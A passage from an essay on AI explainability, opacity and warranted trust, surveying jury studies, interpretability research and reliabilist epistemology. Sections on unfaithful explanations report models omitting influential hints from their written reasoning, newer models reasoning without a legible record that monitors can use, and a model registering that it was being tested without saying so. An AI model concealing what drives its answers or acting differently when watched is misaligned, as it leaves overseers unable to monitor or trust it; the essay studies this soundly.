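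This pattern seems to depend partly on what people can do with an explanation and whether they believe the accuracy figure. Stakes alone can't explain it, because a criminal case can change someone's life as much as an illness can. A defendant can use an explanation of how the software works to contest a decision, but a stroke patient can do little with one. Some jurors doubted that any AI could judge whether a person would reoffend, and saw no single "best person for the job" in recruitment.

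Jurors' views on the medical scenarios were less one-sided than their votes. In the kidney scenario, 33 jurors voted for the system that gave no explanation, but at least ten of them were among the 13 who said it was fairly or very important for the patient to receive one. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the juries' findings as evidence of ambivalence, not a clear preference for accuracy. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from people the decisions would affect.

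A larger online experiment from 2025 also found a difference between medicine and other fields, but a much smaller one. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose one of three systems for an organisation. The first was 75% accurate and fully transparent, the second 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95% accurate and not transparent at all. The mean and spread of the choices imply that each system got about a third of them, so about a third of participants gave up 20 percentage points of accuracy for full transparency, though the choice was hypothetical. The odds of preferring accuracy were 1.88 times higher in medicine than in hiring, but the field, the wording and the participants' accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation.

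### When the result is a surprise

People also want reasons when a system does something they did not expect, even if the surprise is pleasant. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* with a fake dating site and 227 single people in the United States. The site told everyone it normally produced five "Top Picks", then gave each person two, five or ten. Each person also got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a short one or none.

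The researchers had expected people who got ten Top Picks instead of the promised five to accept them without question. But "they were curious," lead author Yuan Sun says in *To explain or not?*, Penn State's news release about the study. According to the paper's abstract, detailed explanations raised trust when the site delivered more or fewer picks than promised, and short ones worked better when it delivered exactly five. According to the news release, however, a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten, and only those who got two needed a detailed one. In both accounts, people who got an unexpected number wanted more explanation than people who got five.

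Each of the nine conditions had only about 25 people, too few to settle how much detail people want. It is also unclear whether ten matches are better than five. S. Shyam Sundar, another of the researchers, suggests that people who get more matches than expected might worry that their criteria are too broad. Their apparent curiosity about a good result may partly have been doubt about its quality.

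People respond similarly to robots. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 students and academics read about robots behaving in unexpected ways, and the more an action surprised them, the more likely they were to want an explanation. This makes sense if people want reasons mainly when their own understanding of a system has failed. Someone who expected the result already has a rough explanation, right or wrong, and a surprise may mean that something has gone wrong.

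### Distrust with and without opacity

None of this shows that premise 3 of the argument is true, that people trust a system less because they do not understand it. The most direct support for this premise comes from medicine. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, ran five experiments with 2,699 people to find out why patients are reluctant to use medical algorithms. They concluded that people find algorithms hard to understand and overestimate how well they understand doctors.

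In one experiment, participants rated their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm finds skin cancer in a scan, tried to explain the process, and then rated their understanding again. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for doctors fell from 5.08 to 4.52, while the average for algorithms fell only from 3.99 to 3.83. The gap shrank by over a third, mainly because people became less sure they understood what a doctor does. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes similar experiments in which having to explain a decision also lowered people's confidence about human experts more than about algorithms.

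Cadario and colleagues then showed some participants a simple picture of how the algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with collections of harmless and cancerous moles and reports which it resembles more. In one experiment, people who had not seen the picture were 0.57 points less willing to use the algorithm than to use a doctor, while the gap was 0.01 among those who had seen an explanation. In another, people who saw an explanation felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as they understood the doctor, but the gap fell only from 1.08 to 0.58, so about half of their reluctance must have had some other cause.

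The researchers also placed two Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. One said only that the app's algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Over 14,013 showings in total, people clicked the longer advertisement 6.36% of the time and the shorter one 3.29% of the time. Clicking an advertisement takes much less trust than accepting a diagnosis, but the result supports a version of premise 3 in which the *feeling* of understanding is what matters. The extra words give a patient about as little information as the padding in the imagined experiment with the gardeners, where the app reported that a leaf "shows features typical of blight".

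People also distrust algorithms for reasons unrelated to opacity. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The researchers coined the term "algorithm aversion" for this reaction. People may forgive a person's mistakes more easily because they expect machines to be nearly perfect. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", among people who had not watched the algorithm fail. These participants followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although they learned little about how the algorithm worked.

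Trust also seems to depend more on how competent a system appears than on how well people understand it. Participants in the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues rated the system they had chosen, and their trust correlated at 0.68 with perceived competence but only 0.10 with perceived understandability. These were first impressions of a system nobody had used. People also trusted the same system more when they read that it was right 95% of the time than when they read that it was wrong 5% of the time.

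The people who understand least don't always trust least, either. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes an MIT study of diagnostic advice from a language model. Non-experts tended to trust the advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the errors. The non-experts presumably understood less about both the illness and the answer, so under premise 3 we would expect them to be more cautious. A fluent answer may have made them feel they understood, as the skin cancer picture did for others, or they may have deferred because they didn't know enough to disagree.

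### Why people ask for explanations and then ignore them

People who say they want explanations often pay little attention to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, when they asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, in most groups with an explanation, and then made a final decision. They spent less than five seconds on this last step in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it did not comply.

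That figure exaggerates how much people ignored the explanations. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen, and Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well. People spent about four times as long on the AI's suggestion when it came with a written explanation, so they were not simply ignoring the text. They also spent 46% less time on suggestions that agreed with their first choice. As with the dating site and the robots, people looked for reasons mainly when something surprised them, and most answers in everyday use are not surprising.

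People can also have self-interested reasons for avoiding explanations, as the business scholar Alex Chan found in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. About 80% chose to see the AI's prediction of which borrower was riskier, but only about 45% chose to see its explanation when they could, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants earned a bonus if the borrower repaid, which was only a dollar according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*. They were more eager than the others to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew it might involve race and gender.

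When Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, the bonus made almost no difference to how many people avoided the explanation. People preferred not to learn that a profitable decision might be discriminatory, but they did not mind explanations in general. Those who did learn that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it. So even an explanation that is free and does not reduce accuracy may oblige the reader to give something up.

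People may also fail to recognise when an explanation is valuable. In a second experiment, Chan's participants said how much they would pay to learn whether an AI had labelled a borrower high-risk because of a two-year gap in employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, since a label based on the gap would now look like a mistake. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%. Low demand for explanations is therefore weak evidence that people would gain little from them.

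Surveys and experiments also measure different things. Nussberger and colleagues asked whether an AI should be explainable, while Spillner and Chan recorded whether a particular person looked at a particular explanation. Someone can want inspectors to have access to a lift's maintenance records without asking to read them. Several jurors wanted explanations so that society could find bias in a system, which only requires that somebody reads them. Premise 1 is fairly secure if it means that people want reasons to be available, but much less so if it means that they will look for those reasons themselves.

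How much accuracy people would give up for an explanation is harder to establish, because the studies that asked them to make this trade used imaginary systems. Chan's study used real loans, but it tested whether people would look at an explanation that didn't reduce accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues suggest watching patients choose between a medical algorithm that vastly outperforms doctors but that nobody can interpret, and an interpretable one that is only slightly better than doctors. Unlike study participants moving a slider, those patients would suffer the consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

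## What is hidden in a learned system, and from whom

The makers of a medical algorithm may be able to print out every number in it even if nobody can interpret it. According to premise 2 of the argument about trust, learned systems often give answers that don't help people understand. Whether that is true depends on who the people are and what they cannot find out. The engineer who built a diagnostic program, the doctor who uses it and the patient don't know different things, and some of what they don't know doesn't keep them from understanding the diagnosis.

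### Opacity to a person at a time

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. Under his 2009 definition, which Boge quotes in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

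The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps it secret, so defendants cannot examine it, but its documentation suggests that people with access could follow it. Other programs are opaque only to people without technical training, and some are so complex that nobody can follow them. Opacity can also end if, for example, a court orders a company to publish its program or researchers find a better way to read it.

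Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. Suppose a language model performs 100 billion multiplications to produce one word. Checking them at one per second would take a person more than 3,000 years, so no human could survey all the steps.

A person might still be able to understand the process without following every step, because the steps may not all be relevant. A physicist understands why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside without following any single molecule. Juan Durán suggests that the relevant elements are those that bear on whether the result is justified, and testing might establish whether it is without anyone looking inside the system. Boge also includes the elements that people need to understand the model, which could be few if somebody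 found a short description of what all the multiplications do together.

The explanation people need also depends on why they want it. Boge cites a conference speaker who asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon whose patients have a 15% risk of dying and a robot surgeon whose patients have a 2% risk, when no one knew how the robot worked. All but one chose the human, whereas the British jurors preferred the more accurate medical systems. Boge thinks the main reason to explain the robot would be to get patients to accept the safer operation. When a company's hiring software ranks a Black woman last, people need an explanation to establish who is responsible. Scientists instead want to understand the phenomenon that the model is about.

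### A network small enough to read

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny neural networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how much can remain unknown when nothing is secret and the steps are few. The smallest network it analyses receives two numbers, one after the other, and has to report the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. The network has ten weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and two hidden units, A and B, which carry a value from one step to the next. Neither unit can hold a negative value, because the network replaces negative results with zero.

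ARC found a set of weights, all of them 1 or −1, that does the task perfectly. If the inputs are *x* and then *y*, the network calculates as follows:

- After reading *x*: A = *x* and B = −*x*.
- After reading *y*: new A = −A + B + *y* and new B = A − B − *y*.
- Score for the first position = new A − new B. Score for the second position = new B − new A.

The network picks the position with the higher score. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, A is 3 and B is 0 after the first step. The new A is −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the new B would be −2, so it becomes 0. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

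A reader can check all this arithmetic without seeing why the method works for other numbers. It works because A − B equals *x* after the first step, whether *x* is positive or negative. The score for the first position is therefore always *y* − *x*, which is positive exactly when *x* is the smaller number. The network is subtracting, and it needs two units only because neither can hold a negative value. A reader who understands this can also predict that without unit B, the network would treat all negative first numbers alike.

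Training produced weights that are close to this pattern but not exact, and the trained network errs on about one in 13,000 pairs. ARC could explain this rate from the weights. The network's behaviour divides into six regions, depending on the signs and sizes of the inputs. It is always right in four of them. In the other two it weights the numbers unequally, by about one part in 2,048, so it errs when they are almost the same. Simple geometry then gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000.

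A larger network in the collection does the same task for ten numbers, with 16 hidden units and 432 weights, and is right 95.3% of the time. The weights fit on a page, and a person could do the 2,880 multiplications of a single run by hand, yet ARC does not fully understand the network. The researchers worked out that one unit holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and that another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. They made similar sense of three more units, but most of the other 11 are too densely connected for this approach. If the network picks the wrong position in some list, a person can trace every step of the calculation without being able to explain, so far, what about the list caused the mistake.

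ARC has a demanding standard. It wants to deduce the network's accuracy from the weights, at least as precisely as someone could estimate it by using the same amount of computation to run examples. Volunteers have since described more of the network's behaviour, though largely by watching the units at work rather than deducing it from the weights. Under a looser standard, people already understand part of this network, but much less of it than they can see. Humphreys first described opacity, in 2004, as arising when most steps in a process "are not open to direct inspection and verification". Every step in the 432-weight network is open to inspection, so the network counts as opaque only if the relevant elements include what the steps accomplish together.

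### The algorithm, the code and the run

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a person can lack about a system: knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of how the code implements it, and of a particular run, including the hardware and input data. A person can have any of these without the others.

Anyone can read the code of ARC's larger network, which amounts to three short formulas, and record its runs in full, but nobody knows the algorithm it uses to find the second-largest number. Its makers chose the training procedure, but training determined the algorithm, and the weights do not come with a description of it. The makers of the gardener's blight app also chose how to train it without knowing what method it learned.

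With conventional software, the difficulty is often elsewhere. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely, while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers, found that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong results for some divisions. The method of division was well understood, so someone who knew only the algorithm would have had no reason to doubt the result. Nicely's program was not at fault, and to find the cause he had to examine the run and compare machines.

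Creel's scheme also shows why publishing the code of a learned system may disappoint people who ask for transparency. Publication removes secrecy and lets outsiders test the system and look for bugs. But where nobody knows the algorithm, they won't learn it from the code.

### Ignorance of the model and ignorance of the world

ARC's network is the reverse of Eureqa, where people understood the program but not the cell. Everyone understands what the second-largest number in a list is, but nobody understands the network.

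When a learned system and its subject are both hard to understand, people may blame the wrong one for a problem. Doboszewski and Elder examine the use of machine learning to make pictures of black holes from radio signals. Astronomers interpret some of these signals using simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, scientists do not fully understand why their simulations succeed or fail. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that some proposed uses of machine learning are problematic because they depend on these simulations, rather than because the learned system is opaque.

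Emily Sullivan builds on this separation in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Households of two groups live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Strong segregation can result even if every household would be happy in a mixed area. People learn something about real cities from this without knowing how a programmer wrote the simulation, so ignorance of a model's workings need not prevent understanding. They do need evidence that the model is connected to real cities, for instance that people do move for such reasons.

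Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it is the main obstacle to gaining understanding from learned systems too. A network that classifies skin lesions from photographs has a well-supported link, since doctors already know that a lesion's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous. A network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces lacked such a link, because no independent evidence supported the idea that the shape of a face reveals orientation. It may have picked up grooming or camera angles instead. Both networks were about equally opaque, but only the first could help anyone understand what it was predicting.

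Sullivan's comparison with Schelling's model is not entirely fair to her opponents. People who know nothing about Schelling's code still know the rule by which households move, and that rule explains the model's result. They usually don't know the equivalent rule for a learned network. Sullivan accepts that someone needs at least a rough idea of how a model works, so her argument depends largely on how rough that idea can be.

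Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Sullivan sets the bar for understanding too low. She claims only that opaque models can provide "how-possibly" explanations, which describe what might cause a phenomenon. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) reports that Räz and Beisbart think such explanations yield at most a weak, "objectual" understanding, in which the connections a person grasps may be only probabilistic. On their view, understanding why something happens requires a "how-actually" explanation, which identifies the real mechanism. A doctor might learn from the skin cancer network that a certain texture often accompanies melanoma without learning anything about why.

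In his objection, Florian Boge distinguishes ignorance of *how* a network learns from ignorance of *what* it has learned, meaning which features of the data it relies on. Evidence that the network's output is linked to the world does little to reduce the second kind of ignorance, because a scientist can be sure that the network has found something real without knowing what it is.

Boge nevertheless thinks that such models can help scientists gain understanding. Scientists might explain how a successful model makes its predictions and adopt its method. They might also look for a different, explanatory model that matches its predictions. Physicists have begun to do this by searching for readable formulas that reproduce what a network does, though so far mostly on data they already understood well. Boge also leaves open whether people can learn about a phenomenon from a model without explaining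 the model.

Oh and Jin argue that even a complete explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not be enough by itself. A model is accurate if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches what happens in the model. Both can be true even if the model does not reach its predictions in the way the world produces the events. For example, a mercury barometer predicts storms fairly well, and physics completely explains why the mercury falls, but nobody learns what causes a storm from that explanation.

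As Oh and Jin say, explanations of models can still help science by suggesting hypotheses, which scientists then compare with existing theory or test by intervening in the phenomenon itself. But the evidence that a hypothesis explains the phenomenon has to come from outside the model. Sullivan would probably agree, since that evidence is the link she asks for. Her critics argue that the better the link has to be, the more scientists need to know already.

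### Orbits and chess

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether an accurate model had learned the mechanism behind its predictions, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network with 109 million weights on about 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. All of the orbits followed Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between two bodies is

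F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the forces themselves. Its forces were badly wrong, though a network that had organised its predictions around Newton's law should have learned to do this easily. The researchers next searched for a formula that fitted these forces, as Eureqa might have done. Searches on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and all were nonsensical as physics, including one that left out the distance between the bodies.

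Johannes Kepler also predicted the motions of planets without a law of force. But he used one shape, the ellipse, to describe every planet's orbit, and this helped Newton find the law. The network seems to have relied on many separate regularities that work for particular kinds of orbit. The experiment shows that scientists could have had a very accurate predictor of orbits, tested it in a sensible way and still reached false conclusions about physics. It does not prove that the network contained no trace of Newton's law, because another test might find one.

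Lisa Schut and colleagues got a more encouraging result with AlphaZero, the chess program that Strogatz thought had found principles it could not explain. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated one set of chess positions from another, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero played better after training on positions that showed it and the pattern was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

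Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied those positions along with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. They worked out the concepts from examples, without being given definitions in words, much as Stuart's radiologist develops a skill. Some of them could then comment on the ideas behind the moves.

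The study tested only four players. It had no comparison group that practised on ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. The filters also selected for concepts that a learner could pick up, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It does show that they could learn some of it, which counts against any version of premise 2 that implies systems that cannot explain themselves can teach people nothing.

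The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. A model can predict a planet's motion correctly while getting the forces that cause it wrong. Chess has no such hidden mechanism. Its rules are known, and an idea about chess is good if it reliably wins games. People who hope to learn from a learned system are therefore in a better position when they can test what they take from it in the activity itself, as mathematicians often can and biologists sometimes can.

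### Explanations that do not match the model

Most users of AI get an explanation along with the answer and do not examine the network's weights or internal activity. A separate procedure usually produces the explanation after the model has answered, so in Oh and Jin's terms it is a model of the model. Like any model, it can leave out or distort what it represents.

Suppose the blight app gives a leaf a score of 1 if it has both dark patches and pale edges, and 0 otherwise. A common type of explanation method varies the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. There are four possible leaves: with both signs, with only patches, with only pale edges, and with neither. The weighted sum that fits their scores best, by the usual measure of squared error, is

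score ≈ ½ × patches + ½ × edges − ¼,

where each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A gardener who reads this will think that dark patches count towards blight on their own. In the app they count for nothing without pale edges. The explanation is not a random guess, since it correctly picks out the two features that matter, but it misreports how the app uses them.

Such mistakes are hard to catch by asking whether an explanation makes sense. If a program diagnoses a tumour and its explanation highlights the tumour, a radiologist will probably be satisfied. But Oh and Jin point out that comparing an explanation with what experts know tests its faithfulness only if we assume the model relies on the right features. If the program had relied on a ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious lesions, a faithful explanation would highlight the ruler and look like a mistake.

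Language models explain themselves fluently, but they produce these explanations by predicting text, just as they produce everything else they write. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

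That explanation was unfaithful but correct. Someone who did not know why 36 and 59 make 95 could learn it from the carrying method, even though the model had not added the numbers that way. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help people understand the world while misleading them about the model. Such an explanation is of no use to a loan applicant who wants to know why a model turned her down, because she is asking about the model's own process.

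Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may still leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. They looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, which suggests that the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

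Both are now old models, but newer ones may be harder to follow in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that needs to write down its intermediate steps leaves at least a partial record of them. As models need to do this less, the text users read may contain less of what determined the answer.

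### How far researchers can see

Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully, by breaking each one down into parts that people could interpret and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now tries to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and to find out why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems.

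Both teams are still trying to look inside models. Lindsey describes translating internal activity into text as tractable, and Anthropic already bases monitoring tools on it, though they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. It trains one copy of a model to turn the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at some moment into a written description, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. A closer reconstruction means the description must carry more information about the original numbers.

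This training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or readable. In principle, the two copies could develop wording that works as a code between them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. They checked such findings with other methods, which is necessary because the descriptions could be misleading.

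Some researchers think the field has become too pessimistic about interpreting neurons. Much of the pessimism came from neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have fewer neurons than concepts, so they pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by the most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

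Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. The two figures also come from different models. If he is right, many networks that were opaque in 2023 were opaque only relative to the tools of the time, as Humphreys's definition allows. But researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still not know how the network uses them together. ARC's researchers could not explain the accuracy of their trained network, even though they could say what five of its 16 units compute and could build a network by hand on the same principle that was right 99% of the time.

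Some parts of a model might also not fit any human concept. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers could locate such a part, measure when it is active and alter it to change the model's behaviour, without being able to say what it represents. They support this possibility with a mathematical argument that an idealised model has more possible internal distinctions than there are finite descriptions, so most of these distinctions have no description. But the same argument would apply to the ways of sorting tomato leaves by exact length, and nobody concludes from this that tomatoes are beyond human understanding. The important question is whether trained models *use* distinctions that people cannot grasp, which Pierucci and colleagues leave to experiments.

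Better tools would at first help only the people who have them. Anthropic's researchers can compare what Claude writes with its internal activity, but a patient who asks it about her symptoms sees only the text. Even if its makers came to understand the model completely, it could remain as opaque to her as before unless someone passed on what they had found in a form she could use.

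## When trust without understanding is warranted

Trust in a source is warranted if there is evidence that the source is reliable in the situation at hand, and such evidence can exist without understanding. A patient takes tablets whose chemistry she doesn't know, on the word of a doctor whose training she has never checked, and hardly anyone would call this foolish. When she asks an AI model about her symptoms, she cannot look inside it and may not follow the medicine in its answer. Premise 3, read as advice, implies that she should trust the answer less for that reason, which is wrong as a general rule. It is harder to say how much evidence is enough and which cases it covers.

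### Colleagues, drugs and simulations

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig made the best-known case for trusting what one cannot check. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone or checked everyone else's part. Hardwig thought it more sensible to say that people can know things through evidence that others hold than to say that none of the 99 knew their own result. A physicist who insisted on checking everything herself would end up with fewer beliefs and worse grounds for them. In a 1991 article he added that this trust depends on colleagues' character, since they must be honest, competent and aware of what they don't know.

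A physicist who doubts a colleague's measurement can ask how he made it, and a colleague who invents data can lose his career. A program faces no such penalty, and the reasons a language model gives for a result may not be the ones that produced it. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI does not fit the usual philosophical picture of science as a network of people who trust one another. In Hardwig's example, at least one author understood each part of the work, but there may be nobody who understands how a learned system reached its result.

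People built the system, tested it and decided to release it. They can answer for their tests even if they cannot explain a particular output. Hardwig's argument therefore supports trusting their reports of how often the system is right, if they tested it well.

Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it works. In both cases, they had evidence that patients got better. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), London concludes that doctors who have a duty to prevent harm should prefer the more accurate AI system, even if nobody can explain it, because a less accurate one misses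 some diseases and leads to needless tests for some patients.

A drug trial, however, covers a defined population. If a trial enrolled only adults under 70, its results are weak evidence about children. The tablet stays the same after the trial, whereas a diagnostic model may receive different images when a hospital buys a new scanner, and its maker may update it every few months. Drug trials also measure how patients fare, while many tests of diagnostic AI measure only whether its labels match those of doctors. London's comparison works when a system has been through something like a drug trial and the patients are like those who took part.

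Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, offer a more general theory, which they call computational reliabilism. They build on Alvin Goldman's idea that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman does not require people to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek say researchers must be able to give reasons for thinking a simulation is reliable. If they can, they may believe its results without following its steps.

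Durán and Formanek list four kinds of reason for trusting a program without understanding it. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can also check whether different models give the same result, consider the past successes and failures of similar methods, and rely on expert judgement. To illustrate the comparison of models, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing regions linked by travel. The two gave nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, but 5 to 10% more of the population was infected in the regional model. The modellers traced this difference to the regional model's assumption that people within a region mix evenly. They therefore had better grounds for trusting the predicted timing than the predicted size.

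These reasons need support of their own, because an expert can be wrong and a test can be badly designed. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit they cannot say where the chain of support ends. They also acknowledge that a method that has long succeeded in one field may fail in another.

The guidance system of the European rocket Ariane 5 reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software could store for it, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Durán (2025) discusses this case in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replying to Paul Humphreys' argument that one sufficiently serious error can destroy the grounds for trusting an algorithm, even if it barely changes the failure rate. Durán answers that such errors occur when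 a reason for trust is missing, inadequate or incorrect. Here, nobody had properly verified the software for the new rocket.

This is a good answer for Ariane, where engineers could have written down the largest number the software could handle and compared it with the planned flight. People usually can't write down such a limit for a learned system, so testers have to look for its limits by trial and may not know which trials to run.

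Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that a reliable program can also lead to unreliable beliefs. They describe a robot that helps police search buildings for hazards such as dirty bombs. If its screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that people should demand a higher success rate when more is at stake. Most users cannot judge this themselves, so they need independent bodies to certify systems for particular users and uses. Users would then be trusting people again, as Hardwig's physicists did.

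### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers try a system on *n* independent cases and see no failures. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, they can rule out any failure rate that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

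After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3%. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in all. For very few trials, the exact equation is better than the shortcut. It shows how little evidence the gardener had when she trusted an untested app because of two correct diagnoses, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

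The trials must also be independent. Three thousand photographs of the same 30 tomato plants are much weaker evidence than one photograph each of 3,000 plants. Above all, the tested cases must resemble the cases people will use the system for. This was the difficulty for the doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example. Suppose 90% of the cases in her model's benchmark are common illnesses, on which it is right 99% of the time, and the other 10% are rare illnesses, on which it is right 59% of the time. Its overall score is 95%, but a doctor who consults it only about rare illnesses will get a wrong answer 41% of the time.

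Testers could report the two groups separately if they knew in advance which differences mattered, but with a language model they may not know. According to Queloz and Beckmann, many internal mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and different combinations of them can do the same task. Two correct answers may therefore have different causes, and one may come from a shortcut that fails on the next patient. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that people need to look at the model's internal process as well as its track record.

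### Fifty physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

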